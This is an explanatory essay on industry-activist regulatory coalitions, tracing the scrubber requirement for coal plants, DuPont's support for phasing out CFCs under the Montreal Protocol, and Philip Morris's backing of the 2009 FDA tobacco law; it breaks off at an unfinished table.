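A utility can reduce these emissions by buying coal with less sulphur in it, or by installing a scrubber. The usual kind sprays a mixture of water and ground limestone into the exhaust on its way up the chimney. The sulphur dioxide reacts with the limestone and becomes a sludge, which the plant has to dispose of. (Washing the coal before burning it is much simpler, but Brady (1982), in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air, Bruce A. Ackerman and William T. Hassler*, a review of the book, puts the reduction at only 20 to 40 percent.)

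The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base its limits for new plants on the best proven system of reducing emissions, taking cost into account. EPA decided that the best system was a scrubber, which at the time could remove about 70 percent of the sulphur. It then needed a limit in pounds of sulphur dioxide per million BTU (a unit of heat). Because American coals differ in sulphur content by a factor of ten, one plant might emit 0.3 pounds and another 3 pounds with the same scrubber.

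In 1971 EPA limited new coal plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu of heat input. A plant burning typical eastern coal, which would otherwise give off about 4 pounds, could just meet this limit with a scrubber that removed 70 percent of the sulfur dioxide. A plant burning coal that gave off less than 1.2 pounds needed no scrubber, and utilities from Illinois to Louisiana were soon bringing in such coal from the West.

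### From the Navajo lawsuit to the 1977 amendments

The Sierra Club and chapters of the Navajo tribe, who were the first to press for scrubbers on every new plant, had no stake in eastern coal. In the Southwest, the cheap local coal was already low in sulphur, so the big power plants being built there had to do very little to meet the 1971 limit. Navajo chapters sued EPA for refusing to revise the limit. Their case, *Oljato Chapter of the Navajo Tribe*, which Judge J. Skelly Wright said raised difficult procedural problems, failed in 1975. The next year, the Sierra Club and two Navajo chapters petitioned EPA to require a 90 percent reduction in emissions.

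Congress was revising the Clean Air Act at the same time. In Ackerman and Hassler's account, House staff who wanted to protect regions with clean air took up the Navajos' solution. The 1976 House committee bill asked for the "best technological system of continuous emission reduction". A utility could have argued that low-sulphur coal met this requirement, but the committee explained in its report that the phrase meant scrubbers or other add-on equipment. The bill failed that year under threat of a Senate filibuster, and Congress took it up again in 1977.

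Congress had to decide whether to require scrubbing and whether to lower the 1.2-pound ceiling. Environmental groups wanted both, the most expensive combination, and utilities and eastern coal producers joined forces against it. Environmental groups and eastern coal producers both disliked the existing rule, which combined a high ceiling with optional scrubbing. The remaining realistic choices were a low ceiling with optional scrubbing or a high ceiling with compulsory scrubbing.

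Eastern coal producers needed the high ceiling with compulsory scrubbing, because a utility that must buy a scrubber has little reason to pay for clean coal from Wyoming. The United Mine Workers and the National Clean Air Coalition lobbied together for this combination. A Sierra Club spokesman complained that eastern high-sulphur coal was "having a hard time getting a market", and a representative of the Natural Resources Defense Council objected that the trains hauling western coal used a lot of oil. In Smith and Yandle's terms, this was the cooperative mode, in which both groups work together openly.

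President Carter's administration had its own reason to favour scrubbers. It wanted power plants to switch from imported oil to American coal, which would increase sulphur dioxide emissions. In a press release that July, EPA (1977) presented scrubbers as the best way to protect public health during the switch and said that most could now remove 80 percent or more of the sulphur dioxide. It added that at least 13 American companies were selling them. These companies also stood to gain from the rule, although Ackerman and Hassler's account is about coal.

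### What the percentage requirement did

The conference committee, which reconciles the House and Senate versions of a bill, added the crucial phrase. EPA's standard for new plants had to include "the achievement of a percentage reduction in the emissions", measured against what the plant's fuel would have emitted untreated.

Under the 1971 rule, a plant could comply just by buying coal that gave off 1 pound of sulfur dioxide per million Btu. Under a 90 percent requirement, the same plant would have to cut its emissions to 0.1 pounds, while a plant burning 10-pound coal would have to cut them to 1 pound. Buying cleaner coal no longer counted towards compliance, because it also lowered the starting point. Washing the coal did count, since the law measured the reduction from untreated coal, but washing alone could not remove nearly enough sulfur to comply.

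The Act still did not mention scrubbers, but this performance standard was close to a technology standard in practice. By the time the rule reached the D.C. Circuit, nobody disputed that even its most lenient requirement, a 70 percent reduction, meant installing some kind of scrubber.

Ackerman and Hassler noted that the coalition accepted ambiguous wording in the Act and never asked Congress to vote on an explicit scrubber requirement. It filled the House committee's report with calls to protect eastern coal. Courts and agencies read such reports to find out what a law is for. Yandle expected bootleggers to pay this kind of attention to detail, though here congressional staff did much of the drafting.

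Protecting eastern coal also had a respectable public justification. One of the law's agreed purposes was to make new plants burn high-sulphur coal where practical, leaving the low-sulphur coal for old plants, whose emissions were harder to control. Another was to prevent states with clean fuel from using it to attract industry. Arguments like these let bootleggers and Baptists sincerely support the same clause.

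### Ninety percent scrubbing or 0.55 pounds

In September 1978 EPA proposed to keep the 1.2-pound ceiling and require every new plant to remove 85 percent of its sulphur dioxide, or about 90 percent averaged over a year. According to Ackerman and Hassler, EPA's planning office preferred to lower the ceiling to 0.55 pounds and let utilities meet it with the cheapest mix of clean coal and scrubbing. White House economists also favoured a lower ceiling. EPA's computer model predicted that the 0.55-pound option would cost hundreds of millions of dollars less than 90 percent scrubbing and produce lower emissions, both nationally and in the more populous East.

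The table shows who would have gained from each option by giving the required reduction and the remaining emissions for three kinds of coal. The calculations ignore averaging periods and credit for washing the coal.

| Rule | Coal that gives off 1 lb untreated | 4 lb | 10 lb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 rule: 1.2 lb ceiling | none, leaving 1.0 lb | 70%, leaving 1.2 lb | 88%, leaving 1.2 lb |
| 1.2 lb ceiling and uniform 90% reduction | 90%, leaving 0.1 lb | 90%, leaving 0.4 lb | 90%, leaving 1.0 lb |
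| 0.55 lb ceiling alone | 45%, leaving 0.55 lb | 86%, leaving 0.55 lb | 94.5%, leaving 0.55 lb |
| Final 1979 rule | 70%, leaving 0.3 lb | 85%, leaving 0.6 lb | 90%, leaving 1.0 lb |

A scrubber that removes 90 percent can meet a 0.55-pound ceiling with coal of up to 5.5 pounds, and a 1.2-pound ceiling with coal of up to 12 pounds. The lower ceiling would have shut the dirtiest eastern coal out of new plants and given utilities a reason to buy cleaner coal everywhere else. But a western plant burning 1-pound coal would have emitted more than five times as much under the 0.55-pound ceiling as it would with 90 percent scrubbing.

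EPA's final rule, issued in June 1979, was a compromise. It kept the 1.2-pound ceiling and the 90 percent reduction, but let plants that emitted less than 0.6 pounds remove as little as 70 percent. The agency projected the following for 1995, assuming the usual wet scrubbers.

| Projection for 1995 | 1971 rule | Uniform 90% reduction | Final 1979 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| National sulphur dioxide emissions | about 23.7 million tons | 20.6 million tons | 20.6 million tons |
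| Extra cost per year | – | $4.1 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Western coal shipped east | 122 million tons | 59 million tons | 71 million tons |

The sliding scale saved half a billion dollars a year without sacrificing any reduction in total emissions. The rule would benefit the coal producers by keeping 51 million tons of western coal a year out of eastern markets (bottom row), although a uniform requirement would have kept out 12 million tons more.

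### The fight over the ceiling

Eastern coal and the environmental groups agreed about scrubbing but disagreed about the emissions ceiling, so the ceiling is the better test of who had more influence. In early 1979 EPA seemed ready to lower it. An interagency working group had concluded that a lower ceiling would not seriously hurt coal producers. The National Coal Association then took its objections to EPA and other officials, and Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia and eventually President Carter joined the discussions. By April EPA had a new analysis showing more damage to eastern coal, and it left the ceiling unchanged. Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Upholds NSPS for Coal-Fired Plants* (1981) reports EPA's position that a stricter limit was technically feasible but would disrupt the coal market too much.

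The Environmental Defense Fund sued, arguing that EPA had given in to political pressure after the public comment period closed. The National Coal Association joined the case on EPA's side. The Sierra Club sued separately because it wanted a uniform 90 percent, and the utilities sued because they thought 90 percent was too much, but all the lawsuits failed.

The court asked whether the pressure on EPA over the ceiling was meant to make the agency consider things the law did not allow, and whether EPA had in fact based its decision on them. It found no convincing evidence that Byrd had exerted undue pressure. The coal producers could easily pass this test, because the 1977 amendments had made the use of high-sulphur coal a legitimate goal. People closely involved in the rulemaking told Environmental Law Reporter that the agency's stated reasons were its real ones. That may well be true, and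 those reasons included the interest of the coal producers, who were the bootleggers in this case.

### What the critics of Ackerman and Hassler said

Environmentalists had their own reasons, apart from those of the coal producers, to favor scrubbers. During the 1970s they had been fighting utilities that wanted to burn cleaner fuel only on days when the air was bad, a practice that is hard to check. A scrubber was a known piece of equipment that worked every day. As the table of coals shows, 90 percent scrubbing was also the best option for anyone concerned mainly with clean air in the West. Ackerman and Hassler accepted that it was a logical strategy for western environmentalists, but thought it backfired in the Midwest, where dirty coal was cheap.

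The most detailed reply to the article was Smith and Randle's *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (1981). Neither was neutral, since Lowell Smith headed a policy staff at EPA and had managed one of the studies behind the rule, and Russell Randle had worked on the same staff. They argued that a scrubber requirement is also easier to enforce than a requirement to burn low-sulphur coal. Most of a scrubber's cost is in building it, so a utility saves relatively little by switching it off. Low-sulphur coal typically cost 20 percent more than high-sulphur coal, which gave utilities and coal companies a constant incentive to substitute the cheaper kind.

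Their main complaint was that Ackerman and Hassler had attacked the wrong rule. The article's figures were based on the uniform requirement that EPA proposed in 1978, but EPA had adopted a cheaper rule. They said that the low-ceiling option cost almost the same as the final rule, and that the 200,000-ton difference in emissions was smaller than the model's margin of error.

They also rejected the charge that the rule would make the air worse in some populous regions. The 1978 proposal would have increased Midwestern emissions by 171,000 tons in 1995, but under the final rule they would fall by 186,000. This prediction relied on dry scrubbers, a newer design that uses much less water and catches the waste in filter bags. Dry scrubbers were expected to be cheaper, but in 1981 utilities were still building their first three full-scale plants with them. When the model used the cost of wet scrubbers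 instead, it showed Midwestern emissions rising slightly even under the final rule.

Smith and Randle considerably weaken the claim that the country wasted tens of billions of dollars, but they do much less to undermine the account of the coalition. They even praised the article as a critique of how Congress and EPA make decisions. The savings they defended came from the sliding scale, which the Sierra Club opposed and which allowed more western coal to go east than a uniform 90 percent standard would have.

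### Why old plants kept running

The rule applied only to new plants. Old plants only had to meet the limits their state set to comply with local air-quality standards. Scrubbers made new plants more expensive to build and run, so a utility could save money by keeping an old plant open.

EPA's model included this effect, which explains why the stricter option in the table of projections did not reduce total emissions. Uniform scrubbing made each new plant cleaner, but utilities in the model built fewer of them and used them less. In the East, the uniform requirement produced 300,000 tons more sulphur dioxide than the sliding scale. The Sierra Club called this a "perverse hypothesis". When EPA reran the model with higher oil prices and less nuclear power, emissions were 100,000 tons lower under uniform scrubbing than under the sliding scale, at an additional cost of $1.8 billion. This was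 $18,000 a ton, compared with $1,161 a ton for the final rule as a whole.

None of these projections deserves much trust. In *Struggling for Context* (2016), the law professor Craig Oren recalls telling an EPA analyst who had worked on the rule that its assumptions seemed to be off. The analyst replied, "Everything we projected turned out to be wrong!" For example, EPA had expected nuclear capacity to more than double between 1985 and 1995.

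Utilities kept old plants running longer than the 30 or so years they had originally expected. In 1977 Congress required modern controls on any old plant whose modifications increased its pollution. EPA then exempted routine maintenance, and consultants began selling utilities "life extension projects" described as repairs. In about 2003, 80 percent of coal-fired plants were still exempt from the standards for new ones, according to *Clean Air and the Politics of Coal* in Issues in Science and Technology. Around that time, EPA estimated that cutting power plants' sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides by 70 percent from 1997 levels could prevent 14,000 premature deaths a year.

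Oren agrees that the cost of scrubbers was the chief incentive to postpone retiring old plants, but he also points to the oil embargo of 1973, the collapse of plans for nuclear power, and EPA's failure to use its other powers over those plants.

Scholars disagree about why Congress exempted old plants in 1970. In *Struggling for Air*, the lawyers Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke call the exemption the law's tragic flaw. *Grandfathering Coal* (2016), a panel discussion of the book, attributes the exemption to political compromise. Oren thinks Congress had a better reason. It set national standards for new plants because it feared that industry would otherwise move to places with clean air and lax rules, and existing plants could not easily move. Congress also expected the states to control old plants, and many people thought oil and nuclear power would soon replace coal.

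Politics mattered in Oren's account too, since West Virginians chaired the relevant committees in both houses. But the exemption was seven years old when the scrubber coalition formed, so it can't be evidence of that coalition's influence. The exemption also doesn't make the utilities bootleggers, because they went to court against the 90 percent requirement even though the exemption protected their plants.

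### The change of approach in 1990

By the late 1980s, acid rain had drawn attention to the old plants, most of which had no scrubbers. In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, Congress capped the power industry's total sulphur dioxide emissions and gave each existing plant a share of the cap, which its owner could use or sell. Owners could choose how to cut emissions. Some utilities installed scrubbers, but many switched from high-sulphur Midwestern coal to low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana, the switch that eastern producers had supported scrubbers in 1977 to prevent. The programme cost far less than expected.

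Congress also removed the percentage-reduction phrase from the Act in 1990, but EPA kept strict standards for new plants, and Oren wrote in 2016 that they still required scrubbers. The requirement on new plants has therefore lasted for decades, as Yandle's theory predicts, but its protection of eastern coal was much less durable. That protection covered only sales to new plants, so most of the market was open to competition once old plants had a reason to buy western coal.

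The 1990 change is not strong evidence against the theory, because circumstances had changed too. Whether pollution from the Midwest was damaging the Northeast had been in dispute well into the 1980s, and Yandle thought new information, such as evidence on this question, could undo a rule. The new information also divided the partners' interests, because scrubbers on new plants did nothing about acid rain from old ones, and the cheapest remedy for many old plants was the coal that eastern producers wanted to keep out.

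## DuPont and the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

New evidence about the ozone layer helped to create a coalition, unlike the new evidence about acid rain that helped to split the scrubber coalition. The American company DuPont, the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), had resisted limits on them for twelve years. In September 1986, sixteen months after British scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica, the company publicly backed an international limit. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that has since ended almost all production of CFCs.

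### How CFCs damage the ozone layer

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They don't burn, corrode metal or poison people, and they vaporise at low temperatures, which makes them excellent refrigerants. They went into commercial use in 1928, replacing refrigerants that were toxic or flammable. Manufacturers later used them in aerosol sprays, insulating foam and solvents for cleaning electronics.

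Because CFCs are so stable, they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy this ozone. Ultraviolet light knocks a chlorine atom off the CFC molecule. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃) and then loses it to a free oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

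ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

### Resistance from 1974 to 1986

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that in the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American capacity for making CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. DuPont and other manufacturers responded to Molina and Rowland by putting $3–5 million into academic research and asking Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also warned that CFC-related industries employed 200,000 Americans. A trade magazine, *Aerosol Age*,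 suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

The manufacturers lost the fight over aerosols. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large household-products maker, announced it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, and in 1978 the United States banned non-essential CFC aerosols. The alternatives were cheaper, and Johnson Wax advertised against products that still contained CFCs. At least one company therefore stood to gain from the move away from CFC aerosols, although its advertising doesn't show that it lobbied for a ban.

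The U.S. ban on CFC aerosols left DuPont with more factory capacity than it could use. Supply across the industry exceeded demand, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. Most European governments refused to copy the ban, so European producers kept their aerosol sales. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 percent of the global market because of the ban.

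In 1980 the EPA proposed extending the limits to other uses of CFCs. DuPont helped organise a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist the plan, and the EPA never adopted it. Yandle's theory predicts that Baptists will fail when the whole industry opposes them, but the plan also faced other obstacles. The National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss from 10–15 percent to 2–4 percent, and the new Reagan administration disliked regulation.

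DuPont's scientists had already identified several possible substitutes, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The company then stopped funding that research. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

### The reversal of 1986

Atmospheric scientists had expected ozone to decline slowly, and the Antarctic hole surprised them. They did not yet agree on its cause. Environmental groups demanded action anyway, and 79 of them in Europe and the United States called in 1986 for a complete phase-out of CFCs within ten years.

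That June, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence. CFC use was rising again because growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost aerosol sales. Steed and McFarland used models similar to those in a 1985 report by the World Meteorological Organization and found that continued growth would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario. They concluded that the world should hold CFC production at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

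In a growing market, even a freeze on CFCs leads customers who expect a shortage to look for alternatives. DuPont understood that a freeze was the first step towards replacing CFCs, and it expected to profit from the replacements. CFCs had become a commodity, which DuPont had to sell to large customers at a discount. The substitutes needed difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so few companies would be able to make them. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the industry expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much as the two main CFCs.

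In 1987, a team of experts assembled by the EPA estimated that the new chemicals would cost 3 to 5 times as much to make as CFCs, which then sold for about $1.50 a kilogram. At the midpoint of each range, a kilogram of substitute would cost $6 to make and sell for about $11. The estimates come from different people and may not be comparable, but they suggest a margin of about $5 a kilogram on a replacement for a product that sold for $1.50.

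Most customers could afford the more expensive substitutes. If a refrigerator contains one kilogram of CFCs in its coolant and foam, a substitute at ten times the price would add only $13.50 to the cost of an appliance that sells for hundreds of dollars. But no refrigerator maker would pay extra voluntarily while its competitors could still buy CFCs, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. Firms that gain from regulation usually do so because it raises their rivals' costs, but DuPont stood to gain from restrictions on its own product.

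### Why DuPont wanted a treaty

After the aerosol ban, DuPont knew that another rule limited to the United States would hurt American producers and leave European ones free to sell CFCs everywhere else. A treaty could instead create a worldwide market for substitutes. DuPont supported the protocol only after American officials assured it that European producers would gain no advantage. It also expected a treaty to be less strict than what Congress or the EPA might otherwise impose.

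The parties disagreed mainly about speed.

| Proposal or decision | Limit on CFCs |
|---|---|
| European producers, 1987 | a cap that still allowed some growth |
| DuPont, 1986–87 | a freeze, and a transition lasting 20 to 30 years |
| Environmental groups and the EPA | complete phase-out within 10 years |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 50 percent cut by 1998 |
| London amendments, 1990 | complete phase-out by 2000 |
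| US decision, 1992 | end of American production by the end of 1995 |

Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, dates the 50 percent cut to 1998, while Maxwell and Briscoe date it to 2000. If production fell at a steady rate from 1987, a 20-year phase-out would have cut it by 55 percent by 1998, and a 30-year phase-out by about 37 percent. The Montreal cut was therefore within the range DuPont wanted and well short of what the environmental groups had asked for.

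The environmental groups got much more of what they wanted after that. The London amendments roughly matched their timetable, and the United States moved faster still. By then DuPont no longer objected to a fast phase-out. In 1991, with substitutes on the way, its executives encouraged the head of the EPA to bring the deadline forward.

### Profit, science, fear and reputation

Profit explains why DuPont could accept a phase-out, but not why the company changed its position in 1986. Its margins on CFCs had been poor since the late 1970s, and it already knew that substitutes would be expensive. A rule in 1980 could have created much the same market for substitutes, yet DuPont fought the EPA's proposal and stopped researching them.

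Fear of domestic regulation fits the timing better. The ozone hole had revived public concern, and EPA officials said that only an immediate 85 percent cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Steed and the director of the Alliance believed strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. Once DuPont expected to lose its old business anyway, potential profits from the new one gave it a reason to help write the rules.

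DuPont's own explanation was that it had followed the science. The 1986 review gives this some support, since it recommended a freeze on the grounds that growth in CFCs would damage the ozone layer. But even while backing the protocol, DuPont maintained publicly that the science did not justify an immediate reduction. Its officials argued that CFCs posed no imminent hazard at current emission levels. This was consistent with their review, but also convenient for a company that needed time to develop substitutes.

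The scientific case became much stronger soon after the signing. Research aircraft over Antarctica found chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the equations above), which linked the ozone hole to chlorine. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent over the northern hemisphere. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Less than a week later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely.

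DuPont official Dwight Bedsole later told Congress that nobody that week had discussed how the decision would affect the company's finances. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe point out that DuPont had already turned towards substitutes in 1986, so management had less to discuss. Concern for its reputation probably affected how quickly DuPont announced the decision. A DuPont vice-president warned colleagues that other producers would go first if DuPont waited, and he wanted the company to get most of the credit.

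Some sceptics of the science argued instead that chemical companies had invented the ozone problem because their CFC patents were expiring. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence on the decision. They had reason to deny it, but they were probably right. CFCs had been on the market since 1928 and an American patent lasted 17 years, so patents on the basic compounds must have expired long before. The volume discounts also suggest that DuPont no longer had a monopoly.

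### Did the substitutes come before the treaty?

In 1986, European producers suspected that DuPont had changed sides because it had secretly made a breakthrough on substitutes. A milder version of this idea, still common, is that the protocol succeeded because substitutes were already available. If that were so, the protocol would have done little more than ratify a change that was happening anyway.

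Dugoua tested the claim by counting American patents that mention any of 14 possible substitutes and comparing the counts with those for a group of industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Before 1987, the average substitute appeared in about five new patent applications a year, with no upward trend. From 1988 to 1992, it appeared in about 21 more a year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400 percent. That method counts a patent more than once if it mentions several substitutes. When Dugoua treated all 14 as a single chemical and compared it with a weighted mix of other chemicals, the increase was about 135 percent.

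Patents rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. This timing is more informative than the size of the increase. If companies had been holding finished inventions, they would have had every reason to patent them as soon as governments signed the treaty, before competitors did. Patents would then have jumped in late 1987 or 1988 and fallen back.

Chemists had known since the 1930s how to make some of the substitutes for CFCs, which are similar molecules with hydrogen in place of some or all of the chlorine. Those that keep some chlorine are called HCFCs, and those with none are called HFCs. One, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production before the treaty. But for most uses, nobody yet knew how to make the substitutes cheaply, whether they were safe to breathe, or how to redesign equipment to run on them. Companies did most of that work after 1987.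 DuPont had made only limited progress by 1986, but it seems to have bet that it would do this work better than its competitors.

Dugoua's estimate covers the combined effect of the protocol, its amendments and the national laws that implemented them. It doesn't isolate the effect of the 1987 signing, and the scientific findings of March 1988 fall within the same period. Consumer pressure after those findings is an unlikely explanation for the rise in patents, because patents rose about as much for substitutes that don't go into consumer products. It is harder to rule out that, without a treaty, governments would have passed strict laws after March 1988 and companies would have done the same research to comply.

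### What the treaty achieved

Every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol by 2009, and by 2017 it had phased out 99 percent of the substances it controls, according to Andersen and colleagues, one of whom had run the treaty's secretariat. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly than the substances were phased out, because they stay in the air for decades. Levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. It cites a 2022 scientific assessment that projected ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

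The size of the ozone hole in any year depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area in 48 years of monitoring. *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record*, a press release from the research institute CIRES (2026), attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around the pole. It adds that the hole would have been larger without the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, and that long-term recovery remains on track.

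A gap in the treaty may be slowing that recovery. The protocol doesn't restrict ozone-depleting substances used as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals, because its drafters assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that industrial emissions are now delaying the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the possible delay from these emissions and space debris at up to a decade.

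The HFCs that replaced ozone-depleting chemicals are powerful greenhouse gases. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, governments agreed to phase them down, which should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

### Why the rule worked

DuPont was the bootlegger in this coalition, but the rule still did what its moral supporters wanted. One reason is that DuPont could profit from substitutes only if its customers stopped using CFCs, so it had no reason to want a rule that looked strict but had weak effects. Eastern coal producers, by contrast, supported scrubbers so that utilities would keep burning high-sulphur coal.

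The protocol also limited the harmful substance without prescribing a replacement, much like a performance standard, so customers could leave DuPont altogether, and many did. Electronics companies, which had bought the most profitable of its remaining CFCs to clean circuit boards, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning before DuPont had a substitute ready. Andersen and colleagues estimate that only 15 percent of the original uses moved to fluorinated substitutes, the kind DuPont sold. Other technologies, better containment of the chemicals, and doing without accounted for the rest. A rule requiring approved chemical substitutes would have been worth far more to DuPont and would probably have cost everyone else more.

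The treaty barred its members from trading CFCs with countries outside it, and members threatened to ban imports of goods made with CFCs. These restrictions protected DuPont from competitors in countries that stayed out, and the ozone layer from production moving there. A fund to help poorer countries pay for the change brought in governments that might otherwise have refused to join. DuPont and the other large producers did not want to be forced to license their technology, and the negotiators agreed not to require it.

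The treaty's members could also tighten it as evidence came in, with advice from panels of scientists and engineers, so the weak first version that DuPont supported in 1987 did not determine how strict it would become. Dugoua argues that the early limits made later ones easier to agree on, because they pushed companies into research that lowered the expected cost of stricter limits.

Environmental groups kept campaigning after DuPont sided with them. At their urging, Congress imposed a windfall profits tax on CFCs, which captured some of the rent created by the shrinking supply. They also campaigned against many HCFCs, which DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40 percent of future demand. DuPont argued that the threat of regulation would discourage investment in substitutes, but Congress limited HCFCs in 1990 and set an eventual ban on HCFC-22.

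Some of the conditions that favoured the phase-out were a matter of luck. CFCs had only a handful of large producers and made up a small part of the cost of most products that contained them, so the customers who paid for the change had little reason to oppose it. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that a climate treaty would have the same advantages, because the costs of cutting greenhouse gases would fall heavily on particular industries.

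## Philip Morris and the US tobacco law of 2009

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro and the largest American cigarette company, spent most of a decade asking Congress to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate cigarettes, on the same side as the country's leading anti-smoking groups. Congress gave the FDA that power in June 2009 with the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. Unlike DuPont, which could profit from the end of CFCs because it expected to sell the substitutes, Philip Morris wanted to go on selling the product it was asking Congress to regulate.

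### How Philip Morris came to support regulation

Philip Morris at first resisted FDA regulation. In 1996 the FDA issued a rule to keep tobacco away from minors, on the theory that cigarettes are devices for delivering a drug, nicotine. Drugs and medical devices have to be safe and effective, and cigarettes can't be, so Philip Morris argued that the FDA would have to ban them. The Supreme Court agreed in 2000 and struck down the rule. After that, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) explains, the FDA needed a new law before it could regulate tobacco.

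Philip Morris was already preparing for a tobacco law. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris's internal documents, attributes the company's change of tactics in the late 1990s to unprecedented legal losses and plummeting public opinion. In 1998, Philip Morris and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years.

In 2001 Philip Morris published a white paper asking for a law written specially for cigarettes. The law would let the FDA regulate ingredients, warnings and claims of reduced risk. The agency could also order design changes, provided they didn't significantly reduce adult smokers' enjoyment. The company denied that it had changed its mind, saying it had objected only to treating cigarettes as medical devices.

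Philip Morris said publicly that it wanted predictable rules. A lawyer for its parent company, Altria, told Convenience Store News (*Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*) that supporting the bill would also strengthen the company's reputation as the most responsible manufacturer. Analysts quoted by Oneindia (2007) thought the company was protecting its market share, reducing its legal risks and perhaps preparing to sell less harmful products.

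The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids led the health groups, working with the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association. According to *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (Redhead and Burrows, 2007), the bill came out of months of negotiations in which lawmakers tried to balance the interests of the health groups and Philip Morris. Both sides then supported it openly, which makes this a clear example of Smith and Yandle's cooperative mode. They had disagreed mainly about how much power the FDA should have. The health groups thought a weak law would be worse than none, because the companies would challenge every new rule in court. The companies feared that the FDA would change cigarettes so much that adults would no longer want them.

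Philip Morris's main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill. Together they had about 38 percent of the market, while Philip Morris had about half. Opponents called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", and a Reynolds spokesman described it as the most anti-competitive bill to pass Congress in decades. The market was worth about $70 billion a year, so each percentage point of market share brought in around $700 million in sales.

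### What each side got

The Act allowed tobacco products on sale by 15 February 2007, the day the bill's sponsors reintroduced it in Congress, to stay on sale without review. A newer product could avoid a full application if its maker showed that it was "substantially equivalent" to one of the old ones, or only a minor modification of an existing product. Any other product needed a full application showing that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". To decide this, the FDA has to weigh the risks and benefits for the whole population, including whether the product makes smokers more likely to quit and other people more likely to start.

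The Congressional Research Service found it hard to imagine a conventional tobacco product passing that test, so in practice a new cigarette has to resemble an old one. Congress also let companies launch new products for 21 months after the law took effect, until March 2011, as long as they had filed a report claiming equivalence. This addressed the industry's concern that the FDA would need time to set up its reviews. The agency received about 3,600 such reports in 2011 and could not review them all on time.

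This grandfathering protected all existing cigarette makers from newcomers, so it doesn't explain why Philip Morris and its rivals disagreed. Reynolds and Lorillard also had plenty of products on sale at the 2007 cut-off, and the U.S. Congress' *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009) does not require a company to compare a new product with one of its own.

The advertising limits better explain Philip Morris's support for the law. The Act ended brand sponsorship of sports and concerts, restricted ads in publications with many young readers to black text on white, and let the FDA impose further limits within the bounds of the First Amendment. Smaller companies need advertising to win customers from Philip Morris, whose Marlboro brand smokers already know. One analyst said Reynolds did not want "the clock to stop" with Camel at 10 percent of the market. Health groups wanted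 the same limits because they believed advertising drew children to smoking, so we can't tell from the limits alone which partner had more influence.

The 2009 Act banned strawberry, chocolate, clove and other characterising flavours in cigarettes but exempted menthol, which accounted for more than a quarter of the market. More than three-quarters of African American smokers smoked menthols, and seven former health secretaries wrote to Congress asking it to ban them too. According to the Congressional Research Service, the exemption was widely seen as a concession made in return for Philip Morris's support. But the top-selling menthol brand, Newport, belonged to its opponent Lorillard, so the exemption may have benefited Lorillard more than Philip Morris.

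The Act also forbids the FDA to ban cigarettes or to require that they contain no nicotine at all. Some earlier bills would also have met one of the industry's key demands by stopping the FDA from ordering any change that made cigarettes unacceptable to adults. The final law left that out, so the FDA can order deep cuts in nicotine if it can justify them on health grounds.

| Subject | What suited established cigarette companies | What health groups got |
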